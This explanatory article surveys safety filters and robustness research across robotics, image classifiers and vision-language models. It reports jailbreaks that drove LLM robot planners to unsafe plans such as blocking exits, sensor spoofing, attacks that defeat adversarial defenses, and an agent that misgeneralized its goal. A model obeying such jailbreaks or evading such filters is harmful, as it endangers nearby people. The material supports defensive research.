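The filter does not take the reason for a request as input, so it responds the same way to a requested motion whether a learning error or an intruder caused the request. Designers also want the filter's output to be safe for every possible requested command, u_des, because they assume nothing about the controller. This is a worst-case guarantee, although engineers wanted it mainly to prevent accidents. They often cannot prove that a neural network will give safe commands, but they can prove things about a simple filter, and a larger network does not make the proof harder.

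### A verified backup controller

The Simplex architecture is an early design of this kind. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a doctoral thesis under Sha, calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

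1. A complex controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody has verified it.
2. A safety controller is simple enough to verify. It may do little more than bring the machine to a stop.
3. A decision module watches the machine and switches to the safety controller when danger is near.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

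The switch to the safety controller has to happen early enough for that controller to work. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. One solution is for the decision module to test each command before accepting it. The module calculates where the command would put the machine one step later, then simulates the safety controller from that point. If the simulated machine reaches a safe state, the command goes through. Otherwise the safety controller takes over immediately, while it can still succeed.

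Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers and software updates on equipment that must not crash. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The malware Stuxnet infected industrial controllers and hid its changes from operators. It drove motors at 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604, when their normal range was 807 to 1,210. In response, Mohan, Bak, Sha and colleagues adapted Simplex to defend against malware in *S3A* (2012). They argued that the physical equipment stays safe whether the complex controller has a bug or is infected.

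An infection poses an extra problem because an intruder may also try to rewrite the decision module. Engineers had already moved the decision module and safety controller onto a separate chip so that an operating system error could not disable them. Mohan and colleagues reused this separation. They also had the chip time the controller's software, which let them detect intrusions that changed its running time by as little as 0.6 microseconds. Both defenses work only if the chip is trustworthy and only authorized engineers can access it.

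Within about two years of Stuxnet's discovery, the same researchers had adapted a defense against accidents to work against attacks. This took some extra engineering but no new theory, though they did have an alarming attack to prompt them. They wrote that people had previously considered such systems invulnerable to security breaches, much as car makers had thought of their networks as closed.

Later designers assumed that either a fault or an attack could make a controller unsafe. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), on drones, describes the switch to a backup controller as a response to "a fault or attack". Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, list distribution shift, adversarial inputs and cyberattacks together as reasons not to trust a neural controller. They run the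 network and the safety functions on one computer, separated by a hypervisor (software that divides a computer into isolated parts). Their experiments, on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, showed that the backup could limit the effects of faults in the learned controller, but did not focus on testing the security features.

### The barrier condition

Switching controllers can be abrupt, like a car whose only response to danger is to slam on the brakes. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, define safety as staying inside a set of acceptable states. Engineers choose a function h that measures the margin to danger. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter then enforces

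$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive number that sets how fast the margin may shrink. When h is large, the machine may approach danger quickly. As h falls, the limit tightens, and at h = 0 the margin may not shrink at all.

Suppose a robot is 1.5 m from a person and must stay at least 0.5 m away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5, which is now 1 m. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −1 m/s. If the person stands still, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s. At a distance of 1 m the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.6 m it is 0.1 m/s. Even a robot that always moves as fast as the rule allows never uses up its margin, which shrinks as

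$$h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

so that about 37 cm of the original meter remains after one second and 5 cm after three.

Now suppose the controller asks for 3 m/s. Perhaps it learned to drive in empty rooms, or perhaps an intruder wants to hurt someone. The filter looks for the permitted command closest to the requested one:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

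In both cases the filter cuts the approach speed to 1 m/s. If the request also includes 0.5 m/s of sideways motion, the filter leaves that part unchanged. It also leaves a request to approach at 0.8 m/s unchanged.

The person's movement counts too. If they walk toward the robot at 0.4 m/s, the robot may add only 0.6 m/s. If they walk at 1.4 m/s, it has to back away at 0.4 m/s, which it can't do with a wall behind it. The example also assumes the robot can change speed instantly. A heavy robot that brakes at 0.25 m/s² needs 2 m to stop from 1 m/s, so it would still be moving at 0.5 m/s when it reached the person. For such machines, engineers include the robot's speed in h, so that the margin accounts for its braking distance.

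The Robotarium, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has used a barrier filter since the 2010s to protect its small robots from the programs that remote users upload to drive them. In *The Robotarium*, Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016) aimed to prevent "accidental or purposeful damage" by these users. Their filter checks the distance between each pair of robots more than 30 times a second, and changes a user's commands only when a collision is imminent. It covers both accidents and attacks because a laboratory that accepts code from strangers can't easily tell a careless student from a vandal.

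The Robotarium let users skip the filter in only one case, when their program scored well enough in simulation. The software ran the program 50 times with random variations and averaged the damage. This average-case test is a sensible way to find poorly written programs, but a malicious user could try to write one that behaves well in simulation and badly on real robots. However, the laboratory also screened applicants by hand.

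### False readings and unwritten dangers

All these guarantees depend on the filter having the right value of x. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 1 m to every distance. When the person is 1.5 m away, the filter calculates a margin of 2 m and allows 2 m/s. When the robot touches the person, the filter still calculates a margin of 0.5 m and allows 0.5 m/s. An attacker who can falsify the sensor's readings could cause the same collision.

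Engineers can allow for ordinary errors with a buffer. If they know a sensor is never wrong by more than 20 cm, they can subtract 20 cm from h to restore the guarantee. But an attacker may cause a larger error. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems* (2022) reports that researchers have inserted false points into the scans of a lidar, or laser scanner. It adds that few had studied safe control when an attacker falsifies both a robot's view of the world and its measurements of its own motion.

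Extra sensors help if the attacker can't reach them all. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) first works out every state that could be true given the readings, some of which may be false. It then derives conditions for a set of states in which the system stays safe whichever readings the attacker has falsified. The method requires some redundancy among the sensors. In a simple version, a robot has two distance sensors and always acts on the shorter reading. One false reading can't then cause a collision, but it can still make the robot stop for a person who isn't there.

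Copies of the same learned model tend to make the same mistakes, so they give less protection than separate sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex idea to perception, and builds on earlier work that pairs different methods so they are less likely to fail together.

A filter can also prevent only the dangers that its designers wrote into h. A robot that keeps 0.5 m from everyone can still park in front of an emergency exit or leave a hot pan on a plastic box. The distance rule forbids neither, whether the robot misunderstood its task or someone told it to do harm. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs recent measurements, a corrective action that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimization fails.

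Users may switch off a filter that interferes too often. The engineers who developed the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The engineers therefore made it wait until an alert pilot would already have reacted. After testing when pilots wanted to pull up, the engineers set the threshold at 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.

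Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a filter adds cost and more parts that can fail. Where cybersecurity is a concern, it also gives attackers more to target, and an intruder who takes over the filter can override every safe command. They recommend leaving the filter out if a simple controller is enough, which gives designers a technical reason to do so whatever they think about the division between accidents and attacks.

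### Robots directed by language models

Some robots now use a large language model to turn ordinary-language instructions into plans. Researchers have bypassed the guardrails of such robots, including commercial ones. A distance filter would still prevent some collisions, but many plans are harmful only in certain contexts. For example, driving to a doorway is usually harmless, but during a fire the robot could block people's way out.

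*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a filter that checks a robot's plans rather than its motor commands. The designer gives RoboGuard general rules. In the paper's tests, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas. The robot supplies a map of the places and objects it has found, and a second language model applies each rule to the map to write precise conditions. If the map shows a person in region 2, the model might write that the robot must never go there. This model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a user can't word them to make it ignore the rules.

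The conditions are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. An ordinary program steps through the proposed plan and checks it against them. If the plan complies, the robot carries it out; otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes one that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always meets the written conditions, so harmful plans get through only when the second model has written the wrong conditions or missed one. In some tests, writing the right conditions required recognizing that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

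The test of RoboGuard used a robot planner based on the language model GPT-4o. It covered seven harmful behaviors, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, each phrased in ten ways. Running all 70 prompts on randomized maps of a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor area gave 210 trials for each kind of attack.

| Kind of prompt | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
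|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a ready-made jailbreak | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Jailbreak from an automated search | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Search with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | not applicable | 5.2% |

The planner's own guardrail looked excellent against direct requests for harm but nearly useless against people who searched for a way around it. RoboGuard did much better, although it still allowed unsafe plans in 5.2 percent of trials, or about 11 of 210. Without the second model's step-by-step reasoning, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. RoboGuard did not interfere with any of the ten harmless tasks. In 35 trials on a real wheeled robot, the automated jailbreaks produced unsafe plans every time without RoboGuard and never with it.

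RoboGuard should also catch accidental planning mistakes, because it checks the plan regardless of motive. The tests support this only indirectly, since every harmful prompt deliberately asked for harm. Ravichandran and colleagues concentrated on attacks because they regarded them as the worst case. They also acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. If a person is missing from the map, no safety condition will protect that person, whether the cause is a dirty camera or tampering.

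Several of the same researchers then combined a language model's ability to interpret context with a barrier function. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that needs no map or list of dangers in advance. A model that interprets images from the robot's camera identifies what to avoid, such as the area around a wet floor sign. Other software locates that area in the image and marks it on a grid of the floor. The distance to the edge of the safe area becomes h, which a barrier filter uses to keep the robot inside that area. CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that could not reason about context.

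CORE's guarantee is probabilistic, however. It covers many settings taken together, and the researchers reserve part of the risk for the worst settings, where the model can't recognize the danger. That is reasonable for accidents if such settings are rare, but an adversary could create one on purpose, for instance by covering the wet floor sign. CORE brings misgeneralization back into a defense that had avoided it, because h now depends on how a learned model interprets a picture.

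Other researchers have added barrier filters to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. *VLSA* (2025) adds a safety layer to an existing model. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes recent filters of this type, some for avoiding collisions and others for dangers that depend on what an object is. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier constraints into the process that generates the movement, instead of correcting the movement afterwards. That may work well against accidents, but it gives up some of the separation that protects an independent filter from an intruder who has taken over the model.

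### Why language models have few such filters

Filters of this kind are common in robotics but rare in language model safety. One explanation is that a robot can measure a distance, but nobody can measure how harmful a sentence is. The barrier condition needs a number that falls as danger approaches and a model of how each command changes that number, whereas a sentence does its harm later and through a reader. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, imagine a child asking a chatbot for help heating food. "Put the bowl in the microwave" is good advice unless the bowl is metal, and they point out that nobody could write down every such constraint by hand.

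It is just as hard to predict what a chatbot's reader will do. Control engineers often treat a pedestrian or another driver as an imaginary adversary who might make any physically possible move, and plan the robot's motion to stay safe regardless. This works because there are limits to how fast people can walk or steer, though it can make the robot move very cautiously. There is no similar limit on what a reader might do with a sentence, so a chatbot designed to be safe with every possible reader could hardly say anything.

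Language models have a partial counterpart to robot safety filters in guardrails that classify and block text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) argues that most of these guardrails can detect danger but can respond only by refusing. Refusal is usually a safe fallback for a chatbot, since withholding a bomb recipe leaves the world as it was, but it is a bad one for a model steering a car toward an obstacle. Chatbot developers therefore had less need for a backup controller than robot engineers did.

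The division between accidents and attacks explains little about robot safety filters. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a different division, between control engineering and AI, each with its own mathematics. Both fields have worked on accidents and on adversaries. Bajcsy and Fisac recommend combining control engineers' methods for staying safe over many steps with AI researchers' models of language and human behavior.

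If measurement is the main obstacle, filters should work for language models whose actions have measurable results, and there is some evidence that they do. Pandya and colleagues built filters for models that drive a simulated car, advise a simulated driver or shop online. They define the margin by outcomes instead of words. For a shopping assistant, it could be the amount by which the user's bank balance exceeds a month's living costs. The filter estimates the smallest margin that will ever occur if the assistant acts as safely as possible from now on:

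$$V = \max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{t}\ \text{margin}(t)$$

Suppose the balance is $2,400, living costs are $2,000 and a $150 bill is due next week. A $300 purchase would leave a margin of $100 today but −$50 next week. The filter should therefore block the purchase now and choose a safer action, whether the assistant misjudged the budget or a dishonest seller misled it.

In these simulations, the filters detected danger more reliably than guardrails trained on text, and the models still did their tasks. But nobody can calculate V exactly for a system this complicated, so Pandya and colleagues had to train the filters by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its actions. A filter trained this way lacks the proof that comes with a verified Simplex controller, and it can misgeneralize just as the model it supervises can.

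## Image classifiers: random corruption and deliberate perturbation

An image classifier chooses a label for a picture, such as "stop sign" or "panda". Robots and self-driving cars rely on classifiers, and both accidents and attacks can make a classifier choose the wrong label. Fog may hide enough of a stop sign that the classifier mislabels it, or someone may cause the same error by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the fog a corruption and the deliberate change an adversarial perturbation. They have mostly studied the two in separate papers, with separate tests and defenses. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that the two are essentially the same problem. Later experiments support this for some kinds of corruption and contradict it for others.

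### Noise, blur and weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, observed that "robustness" in the research literature had often come to mean resistance to attacks. Speech recognition researchers had instead concentrated on street noise, background chatter and wind, which are always present and remained unsolved problems.

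ImageNet-C tests how well image classifiers cope with kinds of damage they have not met in training. It uses photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Each photograph is damaged in 15 ways, including electronic noise, blur, snow, fog and the loss of detail from JPEG compression. Each kind of damage comes in five strengths, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Researchers are asked not to train networks on these images, because the networks would then have met the damage before the test. Earlier experiments had found that a network trained on one kind of blur did not learn to handle the others.

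Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network by dividing its errors on corrupted images by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The newer ResNet-50 averaged 76.7 percent of AlexNet's errors, but it also did better on clean photographs, getting 23.9 percent wrong compared with 43.5 percent for AlexNet. When they counted only the extra errors that corruption caused, ResNet-50 scored 105 percent, slightly worse than AlexNet, so years of progress in image recognition had hardly changed how many errors corruption added.

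A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures how often a network's answer changes across a sequence of almost identical pictures, such as a photograph that slowly tilts. When the object gradually changed size, the network ResNet-18 switched its answer between neighboring frames 15.6 percent of the time, even though nobody had chosen these changes to fool it.

### Adversarial training and data augmentation

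The main defense against adversarial perturbations is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described its goal with this formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is a change the adversary makes to it, chosen from the set S of allowed changes. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training.

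Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it. Mądry and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten categories, and let the adversary change each color value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For each training picture, the computer did the following:

1. It made a random change within the limit.
2. It calculated, for every color value, whether a small increase or decrease would raise the network's loss.
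3. It moved every value by 2 in that direction and brought back any that had gone beyond the limit of 8.
4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 until it had taken seven steps, then trained the network to give the altered picture its correct label.

Training with the seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation. Versions that use less computation can fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against an attack that took one large step, the network withstood that attack but had no resistance to the longer search.

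The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" labeled 45.8 percent of pictures correctly under a 20-step attack. It labeled 87.3 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design with standard training. For an engineer who doesn't expect attacks, the defense would raise the error rate from 4.8 to 12.7 percent, which is a good reason not to use it. Small networks did even worse, and some gave every picture the same label.

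People who worry about weather and dirty lenses more often use data augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random and keeps their labels. In the formula, an average takes the place of the maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,\big[L(\theta, c(x), y)\big]$$

where c is an alteration drawn at random from a collection C. This costs little because the computer does not have to search for anything. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that adding copies of the training photographs repainted in other artistic styles cut ResNet-50's corruption score from 76.7 to 69.3 percent.

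### From noise errors to nearby attacks

Ford and colleagues used geometry to connect the two kinds of error. A color picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Each number runs from 0 to 1, and Gaussian noise of size σ adds to each an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the picture.

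Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can push the picture through it. That part is a weighted sum of all the random amounts, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. It therefore also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many numbers the picture contains. The network makes an error when this part is larger than d. If σ = 0.1 and errors occur 1 percent of the time, then

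$$P\!\left(Z > \frac{d}{\sigma}\right) = 0.01 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{d}{\sigma} \approx 2.33 \;\Rightarrow\; d \approx 0.23$$

where Z is a random number from the standard bell curve.

The noise as a whole is far longer. Its squared length is the sum of 150,528 squares that each average σ², so its typical length is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$$

Random noise moves the picture a distance of 39, almost all of it parallel to the boundary where the classifier's answer changes, and causes an error once in 100 tries. An adversary who knows where that boundary lies needs to move the picture only 0.23, about 170 times less. Spread evenly over the picture, the adversary's change would shift each color value by about 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 255, while the noise typically shifts it by about 25.

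By the same formula, reducing accidents hinders an attacker very little. Suppose engineers improve the network until noise causes one error in a million. Accidents fall by a factor of 10,000, but d only doubles, to 0.48. The attacker still has to move the picture only about an eightieth as far as the noise does.

The calculation assumes that the boundary is flat, that the noise is independent and equally strong in every color value, and that the noise never changes the correct label. It measures straight-line distance and shows only that a nearby error exists, which an adversary still has to find.

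Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the predicted distance to the nearest error with the distance at which an attack could find one. For most test pictures, the two distances were close. In one example, noise of size 0.08 caused a network to label a panda as a miniature poodle once in 1,000 tries. If the boundary were flat, the nearest image labeled as a miniature poodle would be 0.246 away, and the attack found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network labeled the panda as an indri, a kind of lemur.

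The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the assumption of a flat boundary, but it applies to noisy pictures rather than clean ones. Suppose noise of size σ causes errors at a given rate below one half. With a flat boundary, that rate determines how far the clean picture is from the nearest error. Then, whatever the boundary's actual shape, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within that distance of an error. A flat boundary keeps the errors farthest away, and any other shape brings them closer. Protecting typical noisy pictures from small attacks therefore requires making errors in noise extremely rare.

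There is no such guarantee for clean pictures. Ford and colleagues found an exception in a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits. The network resisted small attacks but was no better at handling noise, and its decision boundary was far from flat.

### A defense that failed against attackers but steadied the network

Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow tried to extend adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Logits are the raw scores a network gives each label before it converts them into probabilities. Their method penalizes a network if its logits change when an attack alters the picture:

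$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(\theta,x),\, f(\theta,x+\delta^*)\big)\big]$$

Here f gives the logits, δ* is the attack, D measures the distance between two sets of logits, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues reported that their network labeled 27.9 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly under attack, compared with 1.5 percent for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

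Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the developers' own test with 100 attack steps instead of 20, and accuracy fell significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6 percent of the time. The training had made damaging changes slower to find but had not removed them. The developers acknowledged this result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

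Under a strong enough attack, the defended network did no better than an undefended one, so a security researcher could reasonably have dismissed the defense. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a public model, trained with this method, on a smaller version of ImageNet-P. Its answers changed between frames 41 percent less often, and the improvement extended to noise, blur, weather and digital damage. If an ordinary network changed its answer in 10 of 100 frames, this one would do so in about six. That might be worth having for a camera on a closed production line, where no outsider can alter the pictures. Qi and colleagues cite this case when they argue for judging defenses separately against accidents and attacks.

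The evidence has two weaknesses. ImageNet-P measures how steady a network's answers are, so a network that always gave the same wrong answer would get a perfect score. The models also differed. Engstrom and colleagues attacked one trained on full ImageNet pictures, while Hendrycks and Dietterich tested one trained on smaller pictures. The case therefore shows that a worst-case test can miss a benefit, but not how many accidents the defense would have prevented.

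*Adversarial Logit Pairing* gives a better understanding of performance under distribution shift as one reason for studying attacks, so it is also hard to blame the developers' field for overlooking accidents. Still, the developers judged their defense as security researchers would, and the advantages they claimed for it all concern attacks.

Some defenses that attackers have beaten also fail against random corruption. Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses on pictures with Gaussian noise, including ones that compressed the picture, reduced its number of colors or resized it at random. None of them helped. They had appeared to work against attacks because they hid the information that a standard attack uses to search for a perturbation. Testing on noisy pictures takes far less work than a thorough attack, and Ford and colleagues point out that it would have exposed the weakness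 of these defenses. They recommended that anyone proposing a defense against attacks also report results on corrupted pictures.

Security researchers also had doubts about the standard attack. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should describe at least one realistic situation in which those rules apply. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign and doesn't need to keep the change invisible. If no real attacker has to follow the rules, a defense that fails under them may still have most of its practical value.

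### When one kind of training hurts

Ford and colleagues found that training against either corruption or attack often helps with both, as it would if they were entirely the same problem. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures, though adversarial training did better with blur and noise training with noise. Noise training also gave some protection against attacks, but less than adversarial training.

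Fog and low contrast were exceptions. On the most severe contrast test, the adversarially trained network was right 55.3 percent of the time, compared with 85.7 percent for an ordinary one. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences in brightness, while fog and low contrast make all differences small. If a picture loses nine tenths of its contrast, an edge drops from a step of 50 on the brightness scale to a step of 5, which is less than the change of 8 that the adversary was allowed to make during training.

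Training with random noise did similar harm, although it involves no adversary. In Ford and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, it raised accuracy under one kind of electronic noise from 38.7 to 67.5 percent but lowered accuracy in fog from 60.0 to 54.0 percent. The gains were also easily lost. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network was right 57 percent of the time, but JPEG compression of the noisy pictures, which people could hardly notice, reduced this to 10 percent.

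A defense against one attack can also fail against another. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that an adversarially trained network loses much of its resistance when the attacker is limited in a different way than in training, for example by a cap on the total change to the picture instead of on each color value. A network's resistance therefore seems to depend more on the kind of change it trained on than on whether an adversary chose that change. This is evidence against the division between accidents and attacks as an explanation for the gaps in these defenses.

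Recent results on larger images are less favorable to adversarial training than those on CIFAR-10. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared adversarial and standard training on ImageNet. Adversarial training improved resistance to attack by 25 percent, but it increased error on clean images by 54 percent and worsened performance on corrupted images by 23 percent. A modified version of the training reduced both losses but did not eliminate them.

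That comparison covered both attacks and corruptions, as Ford and colleagues had recommended. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) proposes a new defense against attacks and tests it on both attacks and 19 kinds of corruption. On the corruptions, the defense was only 0.57 percent more accurate than ordinary adversarial training. Some researchers who build defenses against attacks now routinely test them against accidents too.

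### Recognizing unfamiliar pictures

A network can also reject unfamiliar inputs, as the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub did. The simplest way to detect them uses the probabilities that the network calculates from its logits, z:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network classifies every image as a cat, a dog or a truck. If a clear photograph of a cat gives logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probability of "cat" is 94 percent. If a foggy one gives 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the probability of "cat" is 40 percent. With a threshold of 70 percent, the system would accept the first classification and pass the foggy photograph to a person.

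This would have caught one of the errors that Ford and colleagues illustrate. Their noise-trained network correctly classified a noisy picture of a space shuttle with 99 percent confidence, but after compression it labeled the picture "submarine" with 52 percent confidence.

This method can fail because the probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so a goat that looks somewhat more like a dog than like a cat or a truck may get a high probability for "dog". One remedy, called outlier exposure, is to also train the network on many unrelated pictures, for which it learns to spread its probabilities evenly over the labels. This can work well for accidents if the unrelated pictures are varied enough to resemble the unexpected ones the network will receive in use.

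An adversary can get past the threshold by continuing the attack after "submarine" overtakes "space shuttle" at 52 percent, until "submarine" reaches 90 percent. The larger perturbations that defeated iCub's detector worked in much the same way. Detectors built specifically to detect attacks have also done badly. In a 2017 paper, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reported bypassing ten of them.

The division between fields does not explain this difference, because the same researchers worked on both problems and the adversarial one was harder. In 2017, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published one method for detecting misclassified and unfamiliar inputs and others for detecting adversarial images. Hendrycks and Dietterich later listed the work on adversarial images among the defenses that new attacks tend to defeat quickly.

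### Tests on vision-language models

Many current systems, such as vision-language models, answer questions about a picture or describe it rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model usually has an image encoder (a network that turns the picture into lists of numbers) and a language model that takes those numbers as input. CLIP, a widely used encoder, was trained on pictures and their captions.

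Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of robustness on LLaVA, an open vision-language model. They gave it different encoders, asked it to write captions, and scored those captions by their similarity to human-written ones. The encoder FARE is a version of CLIP that was given adversarial training afterwards, while AdvXLCLIP-L was trained adversarially from the start on a very large collection of captioned pictures. The last three columns show how much the score fell between the mildest corruption and the most severe.

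| Encoder | Score on clean pictures | Score under the strongest attack | Loss in fog | Loss from low contrast | Loss from JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 121.3 | 1.6 | 14% | 31% | 11% |
| FARE | 108.7 | 17.9 | 84% | 94% | 8% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 53.1 | 61% | 95% | 3% |

A team that tested plain CLIP only in fog would think it dependable, although an attacker can reduce its captions to nonsense, while testing only against attacks would lead the team to choose AdvXLCLIP-L and perhaps discover its weakness in fog only after deployment. The weakness that Ford and colleagues found in small classifiers remained seven years later in much larger models. It was milder when the models answered questions instead of writing captions. On one set of questions, plain CLIP lost 8 percent in fog and the adversarially trained encoders lost between 18 and 26 percent.

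However, defenses against attacks now reduce ordinary performance less than they once did. AdvXLCLIP-L captioned clean pictures almost as well as plain CLIP, and a larger version did slightly better than plain CLIP on the same set. With enough varied training data, engineers may be able to make a system resist attacks without losing much everyday accuracy. But Malik and colleagues also found that adversarial training of the whole system fails if the encoder is already fragile. With plain CLIP as the encoder, this training cut the average score on clean pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strongest attack still reduced the score to zero.

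Malik and colleagues also tried a defense that needs much less computation, adding random noise to each picture before the model sees it. This raised plain CLIP's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the adversarially trained encoders. It still worked when the attacker knew about the noise and prepared for many random versions of it, but it failed against an attacker who knew the whole system and fully adapted to the defense. They therefore recommend it only where attackers do not know exactly how the picture is processed.

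Models can also misread pictures that are neither randomly corrupted nor invisibly perturbed. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on difficult but unaltered photographs and on objects with misleading words attached. Such a word may be an attack, if someone adds it to fool a camera, or an accident, if a reused box still carries the name of its old contents. Versions of CLIP with adversarial training did worse than plain CLIP on both sets. They got only 34.2 percent of the difficult photographs right, while people manage about 90 percent. SigLIP2, a newer encoder without this adversarial training, did best in nearly all the tests. Jia and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from more varied data, which would be a defense specific to neither accidents nor attacks.

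Other researchers still leave attackers out. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models under 49 kinds of image change and was explicitly limited to changes that occur without an adaptive attacker. *VisMoDAl* (2025), a tool for examining how vision-language models handle corruption, also leaves attackers out and defines robustness by average performance in common situations.

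Saxena and colleagues nevertheless found large failures that an adversary could easily use. Severe darkening, an obvious thing to test, lowered average accuracy on one set of questions by only 1.6 percentage points, while a mild frosted-glass distortion lowered it by 8.1 points. The worst change lowered one model's accuracy by 33.9 points. Turning a picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at full strength. An attacker could do that without any mathematics, and a camera mounted the wrong way up would do it by accident.

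Researchers who work on accidents have also adopted attackers' methods. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compared ways to train a network to read traffic signs in bad weather. The best was a form of adversarial training that uses a learned model of snow or rain to search for the version of the weather on which the network performs worst. Random augmentation with the same kind of weather model needed much less computation, and its accuracy in the heaviest weather was not significantly lower, so an engineer could reasonably choose it instead.

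## Go programs: a hidden weakness that only an opponent finds

Misgeneralization leaves a system's skills intact, unlike a classifier's trouble with fog. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in agents that learn from rewards. One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place.

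The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, reaching the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, so the agent could have learned either one. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

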